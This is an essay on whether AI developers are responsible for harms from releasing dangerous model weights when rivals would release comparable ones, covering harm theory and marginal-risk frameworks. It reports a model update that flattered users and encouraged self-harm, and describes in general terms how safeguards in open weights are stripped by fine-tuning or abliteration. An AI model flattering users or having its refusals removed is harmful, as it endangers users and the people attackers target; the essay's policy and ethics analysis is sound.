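# Moral responsibility for releasing dangerous AI model weights when others would release comparable ones

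## The excuse and the case it is applied to

A replacement excuse is the claim "if I had not done it, someone else would have", used to deny or reduce responsibility for a harm. It comes up wherever several people could do the same damaging thing. Someone with a large carbon footprint can say that the climate would warm just as much without her, and Barry and Øverland's *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions* asks whether she then has any moral reason to emit less. AI developers can offer the same excuse when they publish a model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that turn its inputs into outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone can download, run and modify the model. If somebody uses it to do serious harm, the developer can say that a rival's weights would have served just as well.

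Suppose developer A publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital network, and patients die. Developer A replies that developer B has or will soon have comparable weights, meaning weights that would give the same attacker roughly the same help with the same harm.

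The attack is invented, but frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026). It is less clear how much today's open weights would help an attacker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would speed up the threat. It also cites a joint test by the American and British AI institutes in July, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 exploit tasks. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

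Developers already face A's choice. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

### What publishing weights involves

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, place models on a scale from fully closed, where outsiders cannot interact with the model at all, to fully open, where the developer releases the weights, training data and code. Open-weight models fall between the two. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while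 others let you take it home.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep these filters on, but a person who runs it on her own machine can leave them out. Other safeguards are inside the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Those refusals depend on the weights, so she can change them too. She can train the model further on examples of compliance (fine-tuning), or find the pattern by which the model recognises a harmful request and cancel it (abliteration).

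Abliteration can remove most of a model's refusals. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored models out of 100 on how consistently they refused requests from a would-be terrorist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after. The tools are free, and abliterating a small model takes minutes. The score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the user could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using such models.

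On current methods, A probably could not have built safeguards that nobody can remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. So A had options besides publishing this model or publishing nothing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced attackers.

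Publication is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that now has over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model in the same way. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined attacker can use a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

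The decision to publish is therefore A's last chance to control the weights. A cannot monitor what people do with them afterwards, and Tse and colleagues add that developers cannot trace a given misuse back to its source. In a real attack, investigators might never learn whose weights the attacker used, but the example assumes that they do.

### Four variants of the case

A's excuse is a claim about what would have happened if A had not released its weights. Whether that claim is true depends on what B was doing.

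| Variant | What B does | What happens if A holds back | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | B's weights were available before A published; the attacker happened to choose A's | The attacker uses B's weights, with much the same result | Pre-emption |
| Months later | B would have published some months after A | No attack for now, and perhaps a similar one later | Pre-emption, with a delay |
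| Both used | B's weights are public too; the attacker used both models, and each was enough | B's weights do the work alone | Simultaneous overdetermination |
| B follows A | B publishes only because A did | Neither set of weights is public, and this attack does not happen | The harm depends on A |

The counterfactual difference an act makes is the difference between what happens if someone does it and what would have happened if she had not. Lawyers look for it with the "but-for" test, asking whether the victim would have been harmed as she was but for the defendant's action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law*). The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on a similar idea. In his theory, one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories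 of Causation*, 2001). In "B follows A", the deaths depend on A's release in this way. B's weights exist by the time A makes its excuse, so A can truthfully say that comparable weights are available, but not that they would have been available anyway.

In the other variants the harm is, or may be, overdetermined, meaning that it would have occurred without A's contribution, because other contributions were sufficient or would have taken its place. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) illustrates two ways this can happen. If Alice and Cynthia shoot Ben at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, his death is simultaneously overdetermined, as are the deaths in "Both used". If Cynthia fires a few seconds sooner and Ben dies before Alice's bullet reaches his heart, Cynthia's shot pre-empts Alice's. Cynthia's shot causes the death, and Alice's is a backup that would otherwise have caused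 it. "Already public" is also a case of pre-emption, with B's weights as the backup.

Pre-emption is a problem for the view that causing a harm means making a difference to it. In a standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. She plainly killed the dictator, even though her partner would have killed him if she hadn't. Lewis dealt with this by allowing causes to work through a chain of dependence. Once her bullet is in the air, the partner has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on her. No such chain connects the partner to the death.

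The chain is less certain to hold for A. An attacker who also has B's weights could switch to them if A's model failed halfway through, and while he can still switch, the deaths do not clearly depend on any particular step taken with A's model. Lewis later revised his theory quite radically in response to doubts about how it handled pre-emption. He also thought that simultaneous overdetermination was a poor test for any theory, since people have no clear judgement about it. The Legal Theory Lexicon gives a firmer judgement, saying that we might call both shots causes, or partial causes, but would hardly say that neither was.

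"Months later" raises a different problem, because it is unclear what counts as the same harm. During those months the hospital might repair the flaw, or the police might catch the attacker. Even if neither happens, the attack may fall on different patients. Whether A's release made a difference therefore depends on how the harm is described. It made a difference to the deaths of these people on this day, but perhaps not to whether some hospital would be attacked sooner or later. The delay also matters for B. Barry and Øverland imagine that Tom shovels garden waste into a lake after other people's waste has already raised the water and drowned an islander called Robinson. Tom's shovelling has no causal link to the death. If B publishes after the attack, its release likewise has no causal link to those patients' deaths.

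A will often not know which of these situations it is in when it decides whether to publish. The counterfactual difference is then better expressed in chances. Lewis has a version of his theory for this, in which one event depends on another if the first would have had a much lower chance of happening without the second. Suppose the chance of a deadly attack is 10% if A publishes, 9% if only B does, and zero if neither does. If B's weights are already public, A's release adds one percentage point. If there is only an even chance that B will ever publish without A, the chance of an attack without A's release is 4.5%, so the release adds 5.5 points. Developers call this added risk the marginal risk.

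### What A might be responsible for

"Responsible" can mean several things, and an answer that works against one charge may leave another standing.

The plainest kind of responsibility is causal, and A has it if its release helped to bring about the deaths. Blame is a further question, about whether A did wrong and how far it was at fault. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio points out that we cause many things that we could not have foreseen and could not be blamed for. She also argues, more controversially, that we can be morally responsible for things we did not cause. If she is right, A would not escape blame just by showing that its weights did not cause the deaths. How people ordinarily judge blame is a separate matter. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies how these judgements vary with how easily someone else could have taken a person's place.

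The duty to repair harm, which might mean paying compensation or helping to limit the damage, does not always go with blame. Barry and Øverland describe the common view that a person who harms an innocent bystander typically owes compensation even when she was right to do it, because she overrode the bystander's claim against her. In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas (2023) defends a related point about AI, that a gap in moral responsibility for a harm does not mean that nobody owes reparations.

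### What the excuse is supposed to do

A could mean at least three things by saying that B would have enabled the attack.

The excuse could mean "I did no harm". This is its strongest form, since if it succeeds there may be nothing to blame A for and nothing for A to repair. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what counts as harm. Barry and Øverland observe that if harming someone requires that the victim would have been better off without your act, people who overdetermine a harm do not individually do harm. They may do harm if it is enough to be involved in producing the victim's bad state.

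A could instead say "I did harm but was justified". The replacement claim then reduces the harm that the benefits have to outweigh, but A must still show that the release achieved some good, such as better security. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open models broaden defensive capability and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. CBS News gives the example of Hugging Face, the model repository, which used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. A successful justification clears A of wrongdoing, but on the common view of compensation A might still owe something to the families.

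The remaining use is "I did wrong but deserve less blame". A might say that it was under commercial pressure and sincerely believed that B was about to publish. Strictly speaking, this is the only one of the three uses that philosophers would call an excuse. On the classical understanding, a full excuse removes all fault while the act remains wrong, and a partial excuse would remove some of it. But Bruno argues in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* that ignorance, duress and compulsion, the standard examples of excuses, can bear directly on whether an act was permissible. If so, a developer that pleads pressure or mistaken belief may be offering a justification.

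None of this excuses the attacker, who meant to do harm and did it. The disagreement is about whether A is also guilty, which the attacker's guilt does not settle. Blomberg, writing on responsibility for what others do, quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who holds that each of us answers for our own actions but that "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions".

Some philosophers hold that an act does no harm if it makes no difference to the outcome, which would excuse A if B's weights would have led to the same deaths. Developers reason similarly when they judge a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. Others think A's contribution to the deaths is enough to make it responsible, even if they would have happened anyway. A and B might also jointly do wrong, even if neither could have prevented the outcome alone. Under theories of complicity, the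 question is whether A's help makes it partly responsible for the attacker's crime. Another view is that A should refuse to take part in such things whatever B does. Still others would allow A to publish if doing so prevents something worse.

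## The view that an act which changes nothing does no harm

A's best defence rests on the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which holds that an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. According to Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, philosophers commonly think this the most promising account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of possible worlds. An act harmed someone if she fares better in the world most like ours in which the act did not happen.

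The account is attractive for reasons unrelated to A's case. It explains why even a painless death is bad for the person who dies, since she loses the good life she would have had. It also separates harm from blame. In an example Hanna borrows from the philosopher Ben Bradley, a boulder that lands on you harms you in the same way whether it fell or somebody pushed it. The pusher's intentions affect how much we should blame him, but not how badly off you are.

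Now apply the account to the case in which B's weights were already public.

1. A's release harmed a patient only if she would have been better off had A not published.
2. Had A not published, the attacker could still have downloaded B's weights.
3. He would have done so, and they would have given him roughly the same help.
4. He would then have shut down the same hospital network, and the same patients would have died.
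5. So no patient would have been better off, and A's release harmed none of them.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks A harmed the patients must reject the account in step 1 or dispute the facts in steps 2 to 4. For now, we can assume the facts are right.

In "Both used", the same reasoning clears B as well as A. It implies that neither developer harmed the patients, even though the patients would be alive if neither had released its weights. The attacker still harmed them, assuming that nobody was waiting to take his place. In "B follows A", step 2 is false, so the excuse fails.

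If another attack would have happened months later without A's release, the harm A did has to be assessed patient by patient. For a patient who would have died in the later attack, the harm is the loss of a few months of life. For a patient who would have gone home by then, it is the loss of the rest of her life. If the later attack would have killed other people instead, A's release benefited them. A cannot offset the harm to some people with the benefit to others by saying that some hospital would have suffered anyway, because the account compares how each person fares with and without the release.

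A must also apply the test to the good it claims to have done. If security teams could have found the same flaws with B's weights, A's release did them no good either. A could argue that B's weights were as good for attackers but worse for defenders, though it would need evidence for both claims.

Even if A did no harm, A may still have done wrong. Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, separates the question of harm from the question of wrongdoing, and argues that someone who makes no difference can still do wrong. To conclude from the absence of harm that the act was not wrong, A needs a further premise, roughly that only an act's consequences can make it wrong. Jonathan Glover wrote the classic paper on how far that premise supports the excuse.

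### Glover on adding little and adding nothing

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that the same argument would seem to excuse working as a hired killer or a torturer, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Most of us would not listen to a torturer who said this, but Glover thinks the argument is very hard to refute, especially for people who believe that moral decisions should depend mainly on consequences.

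He separates the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. The first claim often rests on an illusion of size. Saving one person from famine looks trivial beside the millions who go hungry, but it achieves no less than saving one person anywhere else.

In other cases the effect really is tiny. During a power shortage, my electric heater might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody could notice. Glover uses a story about bandits to argue that such effects should not be counted as zero. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week they have scruples about doing this. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers again go without lunch, although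 no bandit has taken enough from anyone to be noticed.

To avoid that result, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. Suppose a hundred developers each add to the stock of attack tools, too slightly for anyone to detect, and together cause fifty extra attacks a year. On Glover's principle, each developer is responsible for half an attack a year rather than none.

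Francis reports an objection that Julia Nefsky raised against a similar way of counting small harms. Suppose thousands of factories release a pollutant that is harmless in small amounts. Each factory puts the same few molecules into people's lungs whether or not the others are running, so if it does no harm alone, it is hard to see how it does harm when the others are running too. Glover offers a possible reply, since he is inclined to say that tiny contributions count only when together they add up to something people can notice. He thinks this looks paradoxical only if you assume that the value of an act never depends on what other people do.

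In an election, by contrast, if one candidate has a thousand votes and yours has 990, your vote changes nothing, and you can't claim a fraction of a victory. The replacement excuse belongs with this kind of case. If B's weights would have served the attacker equally well, A added nothing, and the principle of divisibility doesn't apply. So A has to show that its release made no difference. If a developer says only that its release added little, the principle applies to it as it does to the bandits.

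Glover rejects two quick replies to the claim of no difference. The first asks what would happen if everyone did the same. Like David Lyons, he thinks the answer depends on how you describe the act. It is alarming if you imagine every developer publishing dangerous weights, but much less so if you add that comparable weights were already public, which describes A's act more fully. The second reply is that A is unfair to those who hold back, which Lyons compared to leaving others to push a car uphill. Glover answers that the others have to push harder if you slack, whereas nobody finds it harder to vote because you stayed at home. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the paper, points out that this assumes unfairness is bad only when it burdens someone. A rival that put itself at a disadvantage by holding back a model might well reject that assumption.

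Side effects give Glover a better answer. Showing that someone else would do the job does not show that the total consequences of doing it are no worse than those of refusing. He thinks that people who use the excuse tend to leave out several things:

- **What else you could have done.** The scientist could look for useful research instead, and the people competing for the weapons job might not. A could have given its model to security teams in a controlled environment, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.
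- **Your influence on others.** A refusal on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. Whoever takes the job does no such thing, and the candidates who miss out will only grumble about the job market.
- **Your freedom to object.** A scientist who works on the weapons can still campaign against them, but he will look like a hypocrite. So would a developer that published its weights and then urged others to be careful.
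- **What it does to you.** Someone who acts against his own feelings for subtle reasons may come to despise himself, and Glover thinks that people need self-respect in order to act morally at all.

Glover gives special attention to spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. For example, people sell a currency because others are selling it. A small party that gains a few votes looks more likely to win, so it attracts more. The worry in A's case is that each release makes the next one easier for a rival to justify. "B follows A" is one step in such a spiral. It is hard to say where a spiral begins or how fast it will move, but he thinks anyone who cares about consequences should allow for one whenever it is possible.

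None of this necessarily defeats the excuse. Glover imagines a scientist with no influence, a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work. If side effects are not enough in a case like that, he says, we should accept that the act makes no difference rather than look for an absolute prohibition. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publicise this conclusion, because people who are poor at subtle reasoning but good at serving their own interests would misuse it. Commercial developers might do so too, since they have obvious interests in releasing models.

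So Glover would excuse A only if its release had no bad side effects of these kinds, or if the release's benefits outweighed them. Showing this is much harder than showing that B's weights exist.

### Careers and offset harms

*Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill 2014) applies the same comparison to people who take lucrative but morally controversial jobs to give the money away. If you turn down such a job, someone else will probably take it and do much the same damage, but is less likely to donate the salary. The difference you make is therefore mostly the donations. MacAskill defends earning to donate in this way against the objections that it involves doing harm and that it compromises people's integrity.

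The donor does a large good that would not have happened without her. To match this, A's release would need to bring a large benefit that B's weights could not supply, and it may not. A critic of MacAskill writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre also doubts that people fairly weigh the good and harm they do, because they can feel wholly responsible for the good but less responsible for harm they share with colleagues. The critic quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give away more than it had ever made to undo the damage it caused.

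The comparison is also harder to make than it looks. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) objects to what he calls the Simple Analysis, which compares you only with the person who would have replaced you. That person would leave a vacancy elsewhere, which a third person would fill, and so on. Something similar would happen if A held back. People who would have built on A's model would build on B's, B might time its next release differently, and A's engineers would work on something else.

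The careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument but later partly retreated from it. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) advises readers to question closely anyone who uses the argument to claim that an act has little impact, because the claim needs detailed analysis. It suggests asking an employer what they would do if they could not hire you, and notes that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model is better than anything else available has a weak case for saying that others would release a comparable one.

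In *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, Richard Chappell (2020) defends someone who directly causes damage, using a puzzle he credits to the philosopher Caspar Hare. Polluter has a barrel of toxic waste. She sees her neighbour about to pour his own barrel into the river, pays him to dispose of it properly, and then dumps hers in the river, ruining the farm downstream. Chappell thinks the neighbour is responsible. He would have ruined the farm himself if Polluter had not been there, so she can tell the farmers that they are no worse off because of her. She, however, would have found another way to dispose of her waste if he had not been there.

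A's position is better than Polluter's in one way, because if B's weights are already public, A's release makes no difference even by itself. Polluter's whole plan made no difference, but her dumping by itself left the farmers worse off, since the farm was safe after she paid her neighbour off and until she dumped her barrel. A's position is worse in another way, because A has kept nothing out of anyone's hands, while Polluter kept one barrel out of the river. Chappell also considers a Polluter who would have dumped her barrel whether or not she could pay anyone off, and concludes that she shares responsibility for the damage, though her neighbour bears more of it. If A would have published regardless of B, it seems more like this second Polluter.

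Hare replies to Chappell with a harder case. Someone pulls you out of the sea as a shark approaches, then accepts ten dollars to throw you back in. The shark eats you, as it would have if she had never come along, and she is plainly to blame. Chappell agrees that leaving people no worse off is not always a defence, and says we sometimes have a duty to improve a situation as well as a duty not to worsen it. He adds that he had property damage in mind, and that if the pollution caused deaths, Polluter might have to pay off her neighbour and also keep her own barrel out of the river. A's example involves deaths, so Chappell's defence of Polluter does little to help A.

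### The assassin who fires first

The most familiar objection to the counterfactual account concerns pre-emption. Suppose one of the two assassins shoots the dictator, and the backup would have fired one second later if she had not. On the counterfactual account, she deprived the dictator of only one second of life, and if that second would have been unpleasant, she may not have harmed him at all. The backup did no harm either, because he never fired. The account therefore implies that, apart from the lost second, nobody harmed the dictator, even though he was shot dead. Immerman, who defends a repaired version of the account, says that some philosophers have responded to this problem by suggesting that we abandon the account, and perhaps the notion of harm as well.

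In defence, Hanna distinguishes overall harm from harm in some respect. Invasive surgery harms a patient in one respect even if it saves her life. A heart attack that kills a man just before a flaming cannonball would have hit him is harmful in some respects, because it hurts him and kills him, but it may not be harmful overall. If the man knew that he would die either way, he would have reason to want the less painful death, but no other reason to care which one killed him. That seems right about what he should want, but it is a less convincing answer for the assassin to give the dictator's family, who want to know who killed him.

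The defence also has a technical difficulty. If Alice and Cynthia shoot Ben at the same moment and he dies painlessly, neither shot deprives him of any future life, because the other would have killed him anyway. It is then hard to say how either shot harmed him. To solve this, Hanna adds Neil Feit's idea of plural harm, on which several events can together harm someone when none of them does so alone. On this view, the releases by A and B together harmed the patients, who would have lived if neither had happened, and A's release was harmful in one respect because it was part of that group.

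Plural harm fits "Already public" and "Both used" fairly well. But A still did no overall harm by itself, so the theory needs an explanation of why A is responsible for what a group of releases did. Derek Parfit attempts one in his work on sets of acts, which belongs with the question of joint wrongdoing. A theory of plural harm also needs a rule for deciding which events belong to the group, to keep out irrelevant ones. It also has trouble with cases where the backup never acts. Suppose that B was about to publish but dropped the plan once A's weights came out. B's release never happened, so it cannot be part of any group, and only B's intentions could be included in its place.

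Hanna changes the account to deal with a case from Alastair Norcross, in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage. If Knight had not choked him, he would have torn him limb from limb. The original account therefore implies that the choking benefited the philosopher. Hanna says that when someone acts freely, we should compare what happened with what would have happened if he had not acted on his fundamental intention at all. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt the philosopher. If he had not acted on it, he would have neither choked nor dismembered him, so on the revised account the choking did harm.

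This would stop A from claiming that publishing a dangerous model harmed nobody on the grounds that A would otherwise have published a worse one. It would not change the verdict on B, because Hanna says in a footnote that his revised account agrees with the original where one person's free act pre-empts another's. He accepts that verdict, which means the revised account still implies that the first assassin does no harm. The revision also assumes that people who act freely could have done otherwise, and it makes harm depend on which of an agent's intentions counts as fundamental, which developers and their critics could dispute at length.

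Another response is to let the baseline vary with context. On Norcross's own view, an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been under the appropriate alternative, and the conversation determines which alternative that is. A harmed the patients compared with a world in which no one publishes such weights, but not compared with a world in which B's are public. Norcross accepts that judgements of harm can then play no fundamental role in ethics. A and its critics would agree on both comparisons and still disagree about what A did wrong. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme tries to constrain the choice of baseline by holding that a situation raises particular questions about a person's interests, and that only some of the available acts are relevant to them. Calling an act harmful whenever the agent could have done something better for the victim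 would be too broad, because A could have paid for the hospital's cybersecurity, and so could thousands of other companies that nobody would accuse of harming its patients.

A defender can also keep the account unchanged and explain our reaction to the assassin differently. Glover thinks that we often confuse judging what someone did with judging what sort of person she is. An assassin who is happy to kill is dangerous and deserves our condemnation, whether or not she changed what happened to this victim. That is true, but the dictator's family have a complaint about his death as well as about her character, and they would have it even if she never touched a gun again. Compensation is also difficult to explain this way, since people usually owe it for what they did to someone, not for having a bad character.

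Of these repairs, only plural harm and the contextual baseline let us say that A had any part in harming the patients, and neither settles how much A is responsible for. This is one reason some philosophers prefer a causal account, which *What it means for an event to harm* describes as a popular alternative. On that view, an act harms someone if it causes her to be worse off, and A's release may count as a cause even though B's weights were available.

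### What the account leaves to hold against A

Someone who accepts the counterfactual account can still criticise A severely, because the account is about harm, not blame. A commenter on Chappell's post imagines three people who fire guns into the air to celebrate. One bullet kills somebody, one breaks a car window and one lands harmlessly. The commenter thinks all three shooters are equally guilty, since each took the same risk with the same information. Chappell would not call a shooter guilty of a death that never happened, but he agrees that the most important judgements are about the choice someone made, given what she knew at the time.

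A might have been reckless in this sense, publishing without finding out whether B's weights were public or how much they would help an attacker. If B's weights turn out to have been just as useful, A did no harm on the counterfactual account, but only by luck, because the fact it would cite as an excuse played no part in its decision.

A's motives may also be bad. The same reader describes a man who chases off a car thief and then steals the car himself. The owner would have lost the car anyway, but nobody would think well of him. A developer that wanted the publicity of a dangerous release, and was glad to find that a rival had made one first, could be criticized in a similar way.

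A might also be wrong about B. If B's weights were much weaker than A believed, or B was never going to publish, the patients would have been better off without A's release, and A harmed them even on the account most favourable to A. A sincere belief might reduce the blame, but how much depends on whether A had good evidence for it. A company that badly wanted to publish and relied on a rumour about a rival's plans would have a weak claim to leniency.

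## How developers weigh a release against models already available

Before a developer can justify releasing a model by pointing to another developer's available weights, it needs evidence that the marginal risk of its own release is low. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for assessing marginal risk, defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

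"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that researchers who disagreed about the risks of open models were addressing different questions. Some had shown that open language models could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet. A study can't show that the models increased the risk unless it compares them with the internet. The paper therefore proposes a six-step method for assessing the added risk, and illustrates it with attackers who use AI to search for software flaws automatically.

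1. **Identify the threat.** This includes who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states.
2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws.
3. **Describe the existing defences, again without open models.** Companies layer their defences and pay outsiders to report bugs.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models.
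5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They could use the same models to find and patch flaws first.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes, among other things, that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have.

They judged the marginal risk of this threat to be low at the time, more than two years before models like GLM-5.3. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and the result was much easier for a non-expert to use than Photoshop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies had not shown that open models increased the risks, though the risks were not necessarily small.

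### Which models count as the background

Whether A's excuse holds depends on what A compares its release with. In steps 2 and 3, Kapoor and colleagues exclude all open models from the comparison. B's weights are open, so on this baseline A can't cite them to show that its own release added nothing. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and later definitions are closer to A's excuse.

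The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged against existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies". B's model counts as an existing model if B has already published it. Assessing marginal risk involves the same counterfactual comparison as A's excuse, but it is made before the release and covers all possible attacks.

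The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated risk. In the earlier example, A's release adds only one percentage point to the chance of an attack if B's weights are already public, but the two releases together add ten points compared with a world without either model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the further question of whether the baseline should include a company's own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, the company can cite its last release to defend its next one. The paper also considers counting systems that competitors are expected to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

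*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use several different baselines for comparison, including human performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety rules, found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify deploying a model by how much risk the model adds relative to competitors, and lowered the company's risk tolerance score for this reason.

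### From added risk to responsibility

A low marginal risk means that a release is expected to add little to the chance of an attack, but the families in A's case are asking about one particular attack. Suppose again that the chance of an attack is 10% with A's release and 9% without it. If an attack then happens, there is about a one in ten chance that it would not have happened without the release. The release added little risk, but these patients might not have been harmed without it.

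A marginal risk of zero would at most support the claim that A did no harm on the counterfactual account, and A might still have done wrong. Someone who thinks that contributing to a death is enough for responsibility could accept every number in a marginal-risk study and still blame A. A high marginal risk wouldn't prove that A did wrong, because the benefits of the release might have been even larger.

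Kapoor and colleagues say that their method for measuring marginal risk is not a complete framework for release decisions, since it doesn't weigh the added risk of releasing a model against the benefits of openness or consider the downsides of withholding it. The method also covers only risks that somebody has thought of. They add that the division of safety duties between an open model's developer and its users is unclear. Tse and colleagues, who also recommend measuring marginal risk, treat it as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies open weights for harmful purposes. So neither group offers the measure as an answer to the families.

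### Meta's two frameworks

Meta (2025) put something very close to A's excuse into its release rules. Version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, dated February 2025, started from catastrophic outcomes and described "threat scenarios" that might produce them. A model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta would stop developing it if it could not reduce the risk. An appendix explained that "uniquely enable" meant the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This applied the legal but-for test in advance, so A's model would not reach the threshold if B's weights would enable the same scenario equally well.

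The framework also covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about in the way described "with existing tools and resources". Once B publishes its weights, they are an existing tool, so the framework could stop covering an attack they made possible, even though that attack had become more likely.

Meta had a stricter rule for release than for development. It said it would not release a model that gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario, even if the model did not uniquely enable that scenario. Comparable models could still affect this test, because the control group in the uplift studies Meta describes has "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If that group is already using another developer's comparable model, the new model may provide little uplift.

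Meta's reasoning was also mistaken. The company said that if its model did not uniquely enable an essential step toward a catastrophe, that step was still a barrier, so nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. But if two companies' models each enable the step, neither uniquely enables it, and the step is no longer a barrier.

In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with version 2, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

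| | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Whether the model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| What the test means | The model is "an essential controlling factor", without which the scenario would not occur | The model is "a material factor in a given outcome" |
| "Net new" outcomes | Nobody can currently achieve them "with existing tools and resources" | Nobody can currently achieve them with those resources "but without access to general-purpose AI" |
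| High-risk models | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical-risk models | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |

A model can be a material factor in an attack even if another model could have replaced it. If A's model found the flaw that let the attacker into the hospital network, it was plausibly a material factor, whether or not B's model would have found the flaw too. B's release also no longer affects which outcomes count as net new, because Meta now judges this as if general-purpose AI were unavailable. Meta's older wording remains only in the critical threshold, which a model still reaches if its deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

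Version 2 also closes a possible gap in coverage. The opening section of version 1.1 included models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, but an appendix defined frontier AI as only those that exceed them. Under the appendix's definition, the rules would not have covered a model that merely equalled B's. Version 2 includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

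More models fail the new test, but failing it has milder consequences. Meta can now deploy a high-risk model if mitigations reduce the risk to a moderate level. This should be difficult for open weights, since Meta says it will consider attackers who can train the model further, and Casper and colleagues found that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards. If Meta applies the rule as written, it could rarely publish the weights of a high-risk model.

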